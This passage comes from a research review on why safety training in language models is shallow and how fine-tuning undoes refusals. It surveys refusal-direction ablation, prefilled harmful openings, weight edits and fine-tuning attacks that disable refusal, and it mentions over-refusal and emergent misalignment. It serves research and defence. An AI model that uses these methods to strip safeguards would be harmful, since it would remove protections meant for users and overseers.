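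One fine-tuned model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. Still, all six fine-tuned models wrote twists more often than the control at both 30 and 300 steps, so fine-tuning had probably hidden the ability to write twists without removing it.

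### A small change that acts on harmful requests

A wrapper for safety has to be selective, since a chat model should refuse to design a bomb but still help design a bicycle. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how a small change to the weights could make a model selective in this way. They wrote artificial instructions that each paired an operation with an object, and only the combination could make an instruction unsafe. For example, designing a bicycle and telling the history of bombs both count as safe. They trained a small model to follow these instructions, then trained it to output a blank token for the unsafe ones.

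They concentrated on the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that transform the activations at each token position separately. Let $W$ be a table of weights before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change that safety training makes to it. For an activation $a$, the output becomes

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa+\Delta W a .$$

The second term was close to zero for safe instructions but larger for unsafe ones, where it pointed mostly in directions that $W$ could not produce by itself. Unsafe inputs therefore formed a separate cluster in activation space, most clearly in the deeper layers. With the weights set to $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 pushed the clusters apart. Raising it above 1 made the model with the weakest safety training harder to trick, without hurting its performance on safe instructions.

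Successful jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's refusals, hardly triggered $\Delta W$. The model processed them like safe prompts and carried out the unsafe task, so it must have kept the ability to do so.

The same clusters appeared in the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3. But those models were compared with the plain pretrained models, so the differences include the effects of instruction tuning as well as safety training. The experiments make it plausible that later fine-tuning has little to undo, but they included no training after safety training, so they did not test whether fine-tuning on harmless data would undo it.

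### The first few tokens

Safety training may also be thin in that it affects only the beginning of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They suspected that training had changed little beyond these openings.

To test this, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. At each position in these answers, they compared the next-token predictions of the safety-trained model with those of its base model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

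$$D_k=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\sum_v p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})} .$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. If the safe model gives "I" a probability of 90% and "Sure" 10%, and the base model gives "I" 10% and "Sure" 90%, the divergence is $0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\frac19\approx 1.76$.

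In both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence between the chat model and the base model was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied the first forty.

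Starting a base model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. These models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that a sentence that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect by making a few opening words more likely.

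Fine-tuning can reverse such a change quickly. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the opening tokens had the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. The final ASR was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. After training on a benign dataset of summarised conversations, the ASR was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and the summaries were nearly as good with the penalty as without.

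The penalty's success shows that fine-tuning weakens safety by changing the opening tokens, but it is weaker evidence that safety is shallow. Models that refuse normally do so from the start, so protecting the start should help even if their safety training went deeper. The tests with supplied openings are more direct evidence. The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. This cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied. The model also lost less safety after benign fine-tuning, although fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training.

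Later work has largely accepted this 2024 finding and offered explanations for it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow safety to weaker training signals at later positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly derives that training on the later part of a refusal produces only small gradients, because that part is already probable once the refusal has begun. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes the safeguards of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as concentrated in the first few output tokens, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the safety of current models shallow.

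Different training can spread the change further. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. These models continued to diverge strongly from the base model well beyond the opening on safety data, but diverged little on general data. The method in *ShallowDefend* spreads the change over a passage in which the model assesses the request before deciding whether to help. The usual training methods therefore seem to cause the shallowness, and newer methods can avoid it.

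### From recognising harm to refusing it

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most detailed recent version of the thin-wrapper view. In their account, a model learns to recognise harmful content during pretraining, and safety training builds a route from that recognition to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning disrupts the end of the route, in the last layers, so the model still recognises a harmful request but answers it anyway.

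The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the two versions with extra safety training, Align-256 and Align-10k, after fine-tuning on benign Alpaca examples, either training all the weights or using LoRA.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
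| Align-256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Align-10k | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

Training on the 100 examples took only 25 updates, and even examples chosen to conflict little with safety caused a large loss of safety. But these large losses came from training all the weights. With LoRA, 100 examples did much less damage, and the standard model became slightly safer.

Guo and colleagues report an accompanying drop of about 10% in accuracy on science questions. Llama's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. Llama's Align-256 version also lost 14 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and after 5,000 examples it scored 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The training therefore damaged much more than refusal in Llama. Qwen2.5-7B is a better example of selective damage, because its Align-256 version lost only 3 points on MMLU after 100 examples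 while its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 72.4%.

#### Sharpness in the last layer

To find the weak point, the researchers measured how strongly refusals depend on small changes to each block of weights. For 100 harmful prompts, they computed the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to the weights in the block. The block's sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the averaged product,

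$$A=\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i g_i^{\top}\right),$$

which measures the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Safety training had lowered it about a hundredfold across most of the network. After the 100 benign examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the output weights of the last layer's MLP block. In a model trained on science questions, the same weights became only 1.2 times as sharp for those questions. The researchers concluded that benign fine-tuning had made the end of the refusal route fragile while largely sparing the route to knowledge.

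Part of this contrast may result from the lost refusals. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is small when the answer is very likely, and usually grows as the answer becomes less likely. A model that has stopped refusing should therefore have larger gradients for refusals than before. If it still answers most science questions correctly, its gradients for those answers should not have grown much. This would not explain why sharpness rose only in the last layers, so the location of the rise is better evidence for the routing account than its size is.

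#### Reading and replacing activations

The second line of evidence comes from the activations. The logit lens is a way of reading a model's provisional answer before it has finished computing. It takes the activations $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final step to them, as if there were no more layers:

$$z_\ell=W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_\ell).$$

RMSNorm rescales the activations, and $W_U$ turns them into a score for every possible next token. Guo and colleagues then subtracted the highest score among words that signal compliance from the highest score among words that signal refusal. In Align-10k, this difference became positive near the end of the network. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal remained, and its score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

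The logit lens only lets researchers observe a model, so a further experiment used activation patching to intervene, copying activations from one model into another. The experiment ran the same harmful prompt through the model before and after fine-tuning and copied the activations at the first answer position, one layer at a time. Copying later layers had a larger effect. Copying the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in the refusal margin, and copying in the other direction removed the original model's preference for refusing.

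The 96.9% figure is weak evidence about where the damage arose. A model computes its next-token scores from the last layer's activations at a single position, so replacing those activations should transfer nearly the whole difference wherever it arose. Patching an earlier layer can transfer too little of the difference, because it replaces activations at only one position and later layers can still use the damaged model's activations from the rest of the prompt.

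Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, avoided both problems by replacing a layer's activations with healthy ones at every position and using the last layer only as a ceiling for comparison. Their models had lost their refusals through LoRA training on 100 harmful examples. Refusals returned abruptly when the replacement was made at a certain depth, which was layer 15 of 32 in one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. The layers above it kept their fine-tuned weights but could still turn healthy activations into a refusal, so much of the damage must have been in the lower half of the network.

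The researchers then repeated the attack with the first 18 layers frozen. The model still refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before the attack, and the depth at which refusals could return shifted later, to layers 27 and 28. Zheng and colleagues had preserved Llama-2's refusals by freezing six layers, but against fine-tuning on ten harmless "obedient agent" examples. Training on harmful data seems to break refusal in whatever layers it can change. Benign fine-tuning may still do most of its damage near the output, and running the same test on a benignly fine-tuned model would help settle this.

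#### What recognition leaves unexplained

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a damaged model still recognises harmful requests. They trained a linear probe on each original model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged after the attack. Across six models, the probe still scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time. This supports the routing account. *HARC* (2026) also supports it, reporting that the directions for harmfulness and refusal differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so a model can evidently represent one without the other.

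However, base models with no safety training separated the same prompts almost as well, scoring 91% to 94% compared with 95% to 98% for the safety-trained models built from them. The ability to recognise harm seems to come from pretraining, so its survival is weak evidence that any safety training survived. The probe's scores had also shifted, so with the original cut-off between harmful and harmless, its accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of 72 tests. A later layer that relied on such a cut-off could misjudge a request even though the necessary information was still there. *RefusalGuard* reports more serious damage, finding that ten harmful examples degraded the internal structure behind refusal itself.

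#### Bringing refusals back

If fine-tuning breaks only the route to refusal, restoring refusals should take little training. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 benign examples, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000. General test scores mostly changed little, except on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the Align-10k versions of both Llama and Qwen lost more than 10 points when recovering from full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples.

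They also restored many refusals without changing any weights, by starting the response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In models fine-tuned on 100 examples, this prefix lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for Align-256 and from 59.6% to 2.1% for Align-10k. They argue that a fixed phrase cannot teach a model anything, so the safety knowledge must have survived fine-tuning.

But such a phrase also made base models look safe in experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, and those models had no safety training to preserve. Comparing the two versions of Llama gives a better argument. Both received the same fine-tuning and the same opening phrase, but the version with less safety training still gave far more harmful answers, so some effect of the extra safety data had probably survived. The recovery from ten examples is as ambiguous as the one Zheng and colleagues achieved, because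 refusal is so easy to teach.

Safety training may partly strengthen a refusal response that pretraining had already made available. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes earlier findings that base models already refuse some harmful requests, and that a refusal direction taken from an instruction-trained model also works in its base model. This account would help explain why a few examples can restore refusal and why a little unrelated training can weaken it.

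### Models with nothing to reveal

The thin-wrapper view predicts that, wherever refusal breaks, further training can quickly expose a harmful ability only if the model already has it. If pretraining never taught the relevant knowledge, fine-tuning would have to teach it from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological threats. The team pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. In some versions, they used a classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the final stage of the training data, and kept them. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed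 subject, but about as well on general tests.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous material. Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering suppressed the knowledge about equally well. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

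The contrast was even clearer with benign fine-tuning. Training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that the researchers chose as text unrelated to the dangerous subject, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. As the thin-wrapper view predicts, this training restored knowledge that a model had learned and then suppressed, but did not supply knowledge it had never acquired.

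*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports the result with a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. The method became more effective as models grew, and its effects withstood harmful fine-tuning. However, the paper warns that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt.

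These experiments test a model's knowledge rather than its tendency to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues used models without instruction tuning and tested them on factual questions. The filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when it was included in the prompt. The researchers also tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text in general, and these were not consistently harder to break by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as trying to comply with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. Pretraining filters can thus limit the harmful information a model can provide when it complies, but they may not stop it from complying.

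### Compliance without malice

The thin-wrapper view accounts well for a model that starts answering harmful requests after training on harmless data. The model could already produce such answers, and fine-tuning has weakened whatever made it decline. The view accounts less well for emergent misalignment. Without its wrapper, a chat model should behave roughly as it did after instruction tuning and before safety training, when it tried to help with whatever users asked. Such a model might explain how to hire a hitman if asked, but it would have no evident reason to suggest one to a user who had only complained about their husband.

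The insecure-code experiments of Betley and colleagues also fit the view poorly. Their model still refused most openly harmful requests, so the supposed wrapper was still largely intact. Training on secure code could have removed the wrapper in a similar way, but it did not make the model malicious. A defender of the view could reply that pretraining also teaches a model to imitate malicious people, and that insecure code exposes this ability. Even if that is true, it does not explain why the model would use the ability unasked.

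## Does fine-tuning shift the internal geometry that supports refusal?

Even shallow safety training should survive unless later training alters it. According to the drift explanation, ordinary fine-tuning alters it because learning a new task also changes the model's activations on other inputs, until a harmful request no longer produces the internal state that leads to a refusal.

A related theory about the weights holds that safety depends on their not moving in a few particular directions, and that training on an unrelated task eventually moves them in those directions. Evidence for this theory does not automatically support the claim about activations, or vice versa, because a large change in the weights can leave the activations on harmful requests almost unchanged, and a small, targeted change can switch refusal off.

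### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just before the answer, at the fixed tokens with which the chat format closes a user's message. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted one average from the other:

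$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x).$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation on instruction $x$. For each model, the researchers tested candidate vectors on other instructions and kept the vector $r$ that best controlled refusal without otherwise changing the model much.

A difference between averages says nothing about causes, since harmful and harmless requests also differ in subject and vocabulary. To find out whether the direction matters for refusal, the researchers ablated it. With $\hat r$ as the same vector scaled to length 1, ablation replaces every activation $h$ with

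$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r .$$

If $h=(3,4)$ and $\hat r=(1,0)$, for example, ablation leaves $(0,4)$. Ablation at every layer and token made models largely stop refusing 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding $r$ at a single layer made models refuse even harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

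Replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W-\hat r\hat r^{\top}W$ builds the same ablation into the weights. This raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen 7B on 159 harmful requests from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, the ASR reached 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the default one. The change to each matrix has rank one, so a rank-16 LoRA update to that matrix can represent it. Fine-tuning could therefore disable refusal with a very small edit, although this experiment doesn't show that benign fine-tuning makes such an edit.

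Later work suggests that a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with safety refusals more like each other than like refusals of unclear requests. Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect: the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. However, some components of refusal remained after ablation. *Minionese* (2026) describes two further findings from 2025. One is that many directions, which together form a cone, can each control refusal. The other is that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, with the harmfulness direction found at the request itself and the refusal direction at the tokens just after it.

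### What moves during fine-tuning

*RefusalGuard* starts from the cone picture and measures three changes. The researchers first find $k$ refusal directions in the original model, at right angles to each other, and collect them in a matrix $B_0$. Then they track

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\lVert B_0^{\top}h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},\qquad \text{rotation}=1-\frac1k\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t\rVert_*,\qquad \text{interference}=\frac{\lVert B_0B_0^{\top}\Delta h\rVert}{\lVert\Delta h\rVert}.$$

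Alignment falls if harmful requests move out of the original refusal region. Rotation measures how far that region has turned when the researchers locate it again at training step $t$. If the region is a single direction, rotation is one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, so a turn of 60 degrees gives 0.5. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ extends this to several directions. Interference is the share of $\Delta h$, a training step's effect on a harmful request, that falls inside the refusal region. The table shows these measures for Llama-3.1-8B during one run of standard fine-tuning.

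| Training steps | Alignment | Rotation | Interference | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

All four quantities change steadily, so we can't tell from this run which change drives the others. *RefusalGuard* also doesn't state what data the run used, and its other plot of these measures comes from training on ten harmful examples. The starting alignment of 0.91 is surprisingly high, because it means that about 83% (0.91 squared) of an activation's squared length lies inside the refusal region. That region seems to consist of only four directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so it may well contain more than refusal.

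The stronger evidence comes from holding the geometry in place. The method freezes the model's weights and trains small edits that turn an activation $h$ into $\tilde h$. It penalises the part of each edit that falls inside the refusal region:

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\lVert B_0B_0^{\top}(\tilde h-h)\rVert^2 .$$

With $\lambda=0$, the ASR after training was 41%. With $\lambda=0.1$, it was 12%, and the score on the new task fell by less than one point. With $\lambda=0.5$, the ASR stayed at its original 7%, and the score fell by about three points. As with LwF, the penalty acts on the new task's own data, so it couldn't have taught the model to refuse. It's less clear whether the penalty has to target the refusal directions. The researchers varied the number of directions, the layer and the strength of the penalty, but did not report penalising a random region of the same size.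 If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from restricting training in general.

The method also helped with clearly benign data. After LoRA training on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 33% to 40%. With the penalised edits, the ASR was 3.5% to 5.5%, and accuracy on the new tasks was about two points lower. The experiment with different values of $\lambda$ isolates the penalty's effect better, because this comparison also changes the training method.

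Among the five layers measured in *RefusalGuard*, the refusal region rotated most in layer 16 of 32, and less in layers 8 and 24. This resembles the result of Lee and colleagues, who traced much of the damage from harmful fine-tuning to the lower half of the network. Guo and colleagues placed the damage from benign fine-tuning in the last layers. *RefusalGuard* doesn't contradict this, because it gives no measurements beyond layer 24.

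### A small share of the weights

The weight-based theory begins with a finding by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight in two Llama-2 chat models by

$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb E\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions. Then they selected weights that ranked high for safety, excluding those that also ranked high for ordinary instructions.

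The selected weights made up about 3% of the model's seven billion, or roughly 210 million. Setting them to zero raised the ASR from 0% to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests changed little. Those tests are multiple-choice, and Joshi and colleagues found that damaged models still do well on tests of that kind. Removing the weights may therefore have harmed free-form writing more than the scores show.

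Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights that support refusal helped only against minor changes to the model. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Fine-tuning may therefore remove refusal by changing other weights.

### Why a harmless update might bend towards danger

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calculates that, if safety depends on such a small part of the model, training on mathematics should almost always miss it. The paper then argues that this result stops holding during training.

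Take the damage to be the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers to safety-related prompts. Suppose the safety-trained model $\pi_{\theta^*}$ gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers. The damage then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, $\pi_\theta$:

$$D(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

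The damage is smallest at $\theta^*$, so the quadratic term is the first that matters, as in the curvature approximation for forgetting:

$$D\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta=\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j a_j^2 .$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix of the safety-trained model, and its diagonal entries are the importance scores in EWC. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ measures the curvature along the $j$-th eigenvector, and $a_j$ is the distance the weights move in that direction. The theory assumes that nearly all the curvature lies along the top $d$ eigenvectors, so movement in any other direction has almost no effect on safety.

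Now let the update be a random arrow of length 1 in a space of $n$ weights. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each is $1/n$ on average. The expected squared overlap with the sensitive directions is therefore

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert Pg\rVert^2=\frac dn ,$$

where $g$ is the update and $P$ projects it onto those directions. With 10 sensitive directions among 7 billion weights, the result is $10/(7\times10^9)$, or about 1.4 in a billion. A random update would be practically harmless.

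Fine-tuning is not random, and its direction changes as it proceeds. Treat gradient descent as continuous movement, $\dot\theta=-g(\theta)$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the new task's loss. Differentiating once more gives the acceleration, $\ddot\theta=\nabla g\,g$, and hence

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g+O(t^3).$$

Even if $g$ starts at right angles to every sensitive direction, so the first term does no damage, $\nabla g\,g$ may have a component along one of them.

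Two weights are enough to illustrate this. Let $w$ matter only for the task and $s$ only for safety, and let the task loss be $-w+c\,ws$. At the starting point, $w=s=0$, the loss has no slope in the $s$ direction, so training begins by increasing $w$ alone, with $w\approx t$. But the slope in the $s$ direction is $cw$, which grows as $w$ does. Training therefore starts to push $s$ as well, giving $s\approx-ct^2/2$. If safety has curvature $\lambda$ in that direction, the damage is

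$$\tfrac12\lambda s^2\approx\tfrac18\lambda c^2t^4 .$$

In general, the damage after training for time $t$ is at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends into the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the distance moved along them grows in proportion to $t$ and the damage in proportion to $t^2$, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by four.

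#### What the derivation assumes

Besides the concentration of curvature, the result assumes a smooth loss and very small training steps, and it applies only early in training. An appendix relaxes the assumption that the original model is perfect, requiring only that the damage near $\theta^*$ be at least roughly quadratic. The crucial assumption is that $\gamma$ isn't zero, and the paper's claim that damage is inevitable holds only for tasks that meet this condition. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that training on school arithmetic, for example, will bend towards safety-critical directions.

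The proof also has a gap. The quadratic formula for damage has an error that can grow as the cube of the distance moved, and that distance grows roughly as $t$, so the bound subtracts a term of order $t^3$ from one of order $t^4$. At $t=0.1$, $t^3$ is ten times $t^4$, and the ratio increases as $t$ approaches zero, where the approximations are supposed to hold. A more careful argument might close the gap, but the published proof doesn't establish the fourth-power law.

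The experiments test other parts of the theory. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions. A few eigenvalues dominated. But if each answer contributes one gradient, the Fisher matrix has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, which would guarantee much of this concentration.

They also computed an overlap score, in effect $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$, for seven fine-tuning datasets. The score mostly separated the datasets that did more harm from those that did less when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. They did not measure how damage grows with time, or $\gamma$, which they thought would take too much compute. LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems left Llama's average harmfulness at 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before, so the predicted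 damage does not always appear.

The checkpoints in *RefusalGuard* allow a rough check on the growth rate. Attack success rate (ASR) had risen by 4 points after 100 steps, 10 after 200 and 16 after 400. The first doubling of training time multiplied the increase by 2.5 and the second by 1.6, both well below the factor of 16 that the theory predicts. This isn't a strict test, because ASR is not the theory's measure of damage and the approximation may no longer hold by 100 steps. Still, the run shows no clear sign of accelerating damage.

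Measurements of curvature also conflict with the theory, which places safety in sharply curved directions. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made most of the network much flatter for refusals. Both could be right if the remaining curvature is low but concentrated in a few directions. But the same movement of the weights would then do less damage than the theory suggests.

### More harm without more drift

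Limiting activation drift did not preserve safety in one experiment, which suggests that drift does not cause the loss. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its activations could move from the original model's. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance stayed at about 35, but the share of responses that a moderation model classified as harmful rose from 12% to 59%. Ordinary training on a benign task moved the activations further than the harmful training did.

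Limiting the distance in weights gave the same result. The distance went from 0.90 at step 60 to 0.88 at step 600, while harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%. A benign task moved the weights by more than 2. Both tests optimised for harmful behaviour within a fixed distance, whereas damage from mathematics data is accidental. Even so, the results rule out total distance as a measure of safety, because the effect on refusal also depends on the direction of the change.

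In another test, Lu and colleagues used rank-one LoRA, adding $\Delta W=BA^{\top}$ to each weight matrix, with $A$ fixed at random and only $B$ trained. Harmful behaviour returned in every trial. They conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in the space of weights, which would also explain why freezing 3% of the weights offers little protection. But $A$ only determines which input feature triggers the change. Training $B$ could still produce a change in any output direction, including the reverse of the refusal direction. The experiment shows that many different weight changes can disable refusal, but they may all do so through the same change in the activations.

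The defence that Lu and colleagues propose supports this reading. It penalises changes to the final activations just before the first word of the answer on a few harmful requests, but lets the rest of the network change. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on datasets in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. When the defence used eight harmful requests, an average of 5.7% of responses were harmful, compared with 70.7% without it. Performance on the benign tasks was about the same in both cases. With the best rival defence, which constrains the output tokens, 25.1% of responses were harmful.

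Holding the final activations on a request fixed nearly determines the first word of the answer, so it is unsurprising that the model refuses the anchor requests. But even a single anchor kept the share of harmful answers below 10% on requests the model had not seen in training. Different harmful requests must therefore share much of what leads the model to refuse.

### Safer answers from a rotated direction

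The table from *RefusalGuard* suggests that rotation of the refusal directions is a warning sign. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by comparing training methods that affect safety in opposite ways. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on three tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The replay methods added the same 500 stored examples to each, 350 of them harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that look harmful. The loss was

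$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{replay}}+\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\lVert f_\theta(x_r)-f_0(x_r)\rVert^2 .$$

Setting $\beta=1$ trains the model on the stored answers, which refuse the harmful requests and comply with the harmless ones. Setting $\alpha=1$ trains it to match the original model's scores $f_0$ for every possible next token in those answers, a form of distillation. Switching each term on or off gives four kinds of training.

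The table shows averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of 500 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused. The cosine compares the final refusal direction with the original one, so 1 means no rotation. The last column shows how many of each model's refusals disappeared when the researchers removed its current refusal direction.

| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal | Cosine | Refusals removed by ablation |
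|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1.000 | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.737 | −29% |
| Mistral, replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.718 | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.976 | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 0.960 | 30% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1.000 | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.891 | 65% |
| Llama, replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.827 | 6% |
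| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 0.995 | 71% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 0.992 | 54% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with replay rotated the refusal direction by almost the same angle, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 69.6% without replay and 1.0% with it. In Llama, replay rotated the direction more than training on the tasks alone but gave the lowest ASR. A cosine measures how far a direction has turned but not which way, so it can't distinguish damage from improvement. The length of the refusal vector can't distinguish them either. Replay shortened the vector in both models and distillation barely changed it, but replay gave the lower ASR.

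Replay clearly increased over-refusal in Mistral, but the effect is hard to see in Llama, which already refused most of the suspicious-looking harmless requests. On an easier set, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with replay and was 4.5% with distillation. Staying close to the original model keeps the geometry in place, which protects whatever safety the model had. This was good for Llama, but Mistral had little safety to begin with and still complied with nearly half of harmful requests.

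The two models also differ in how much refusal depends on the extracted direction. In Llama, removing it eliminated 69% of refusals before fine-tuning and 65% of those that remained after training on the tasks alone, but only 6% after replay. Llama seems to have learned to refuse in another way during replay, though the direction may have moved to another layer, since the researchers checked just one. In Mistral, removing the direction eliminated only 42% of refusals even before fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues searched every layer, but these researchers used only the middle one, so they may have missed a better direction. The negative figure for Mistral means that removing the direction increased refusals, though from a base of only 15% of requests.

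These ablation tests used 60 harmful requests per model. The difference between replay and distillation appeared again with other random seeds and in a smaller check on Gemma-2-9B, where ablation removed 15% of refusals after replay and 59% after distillation.

### A direction without a territory of its own

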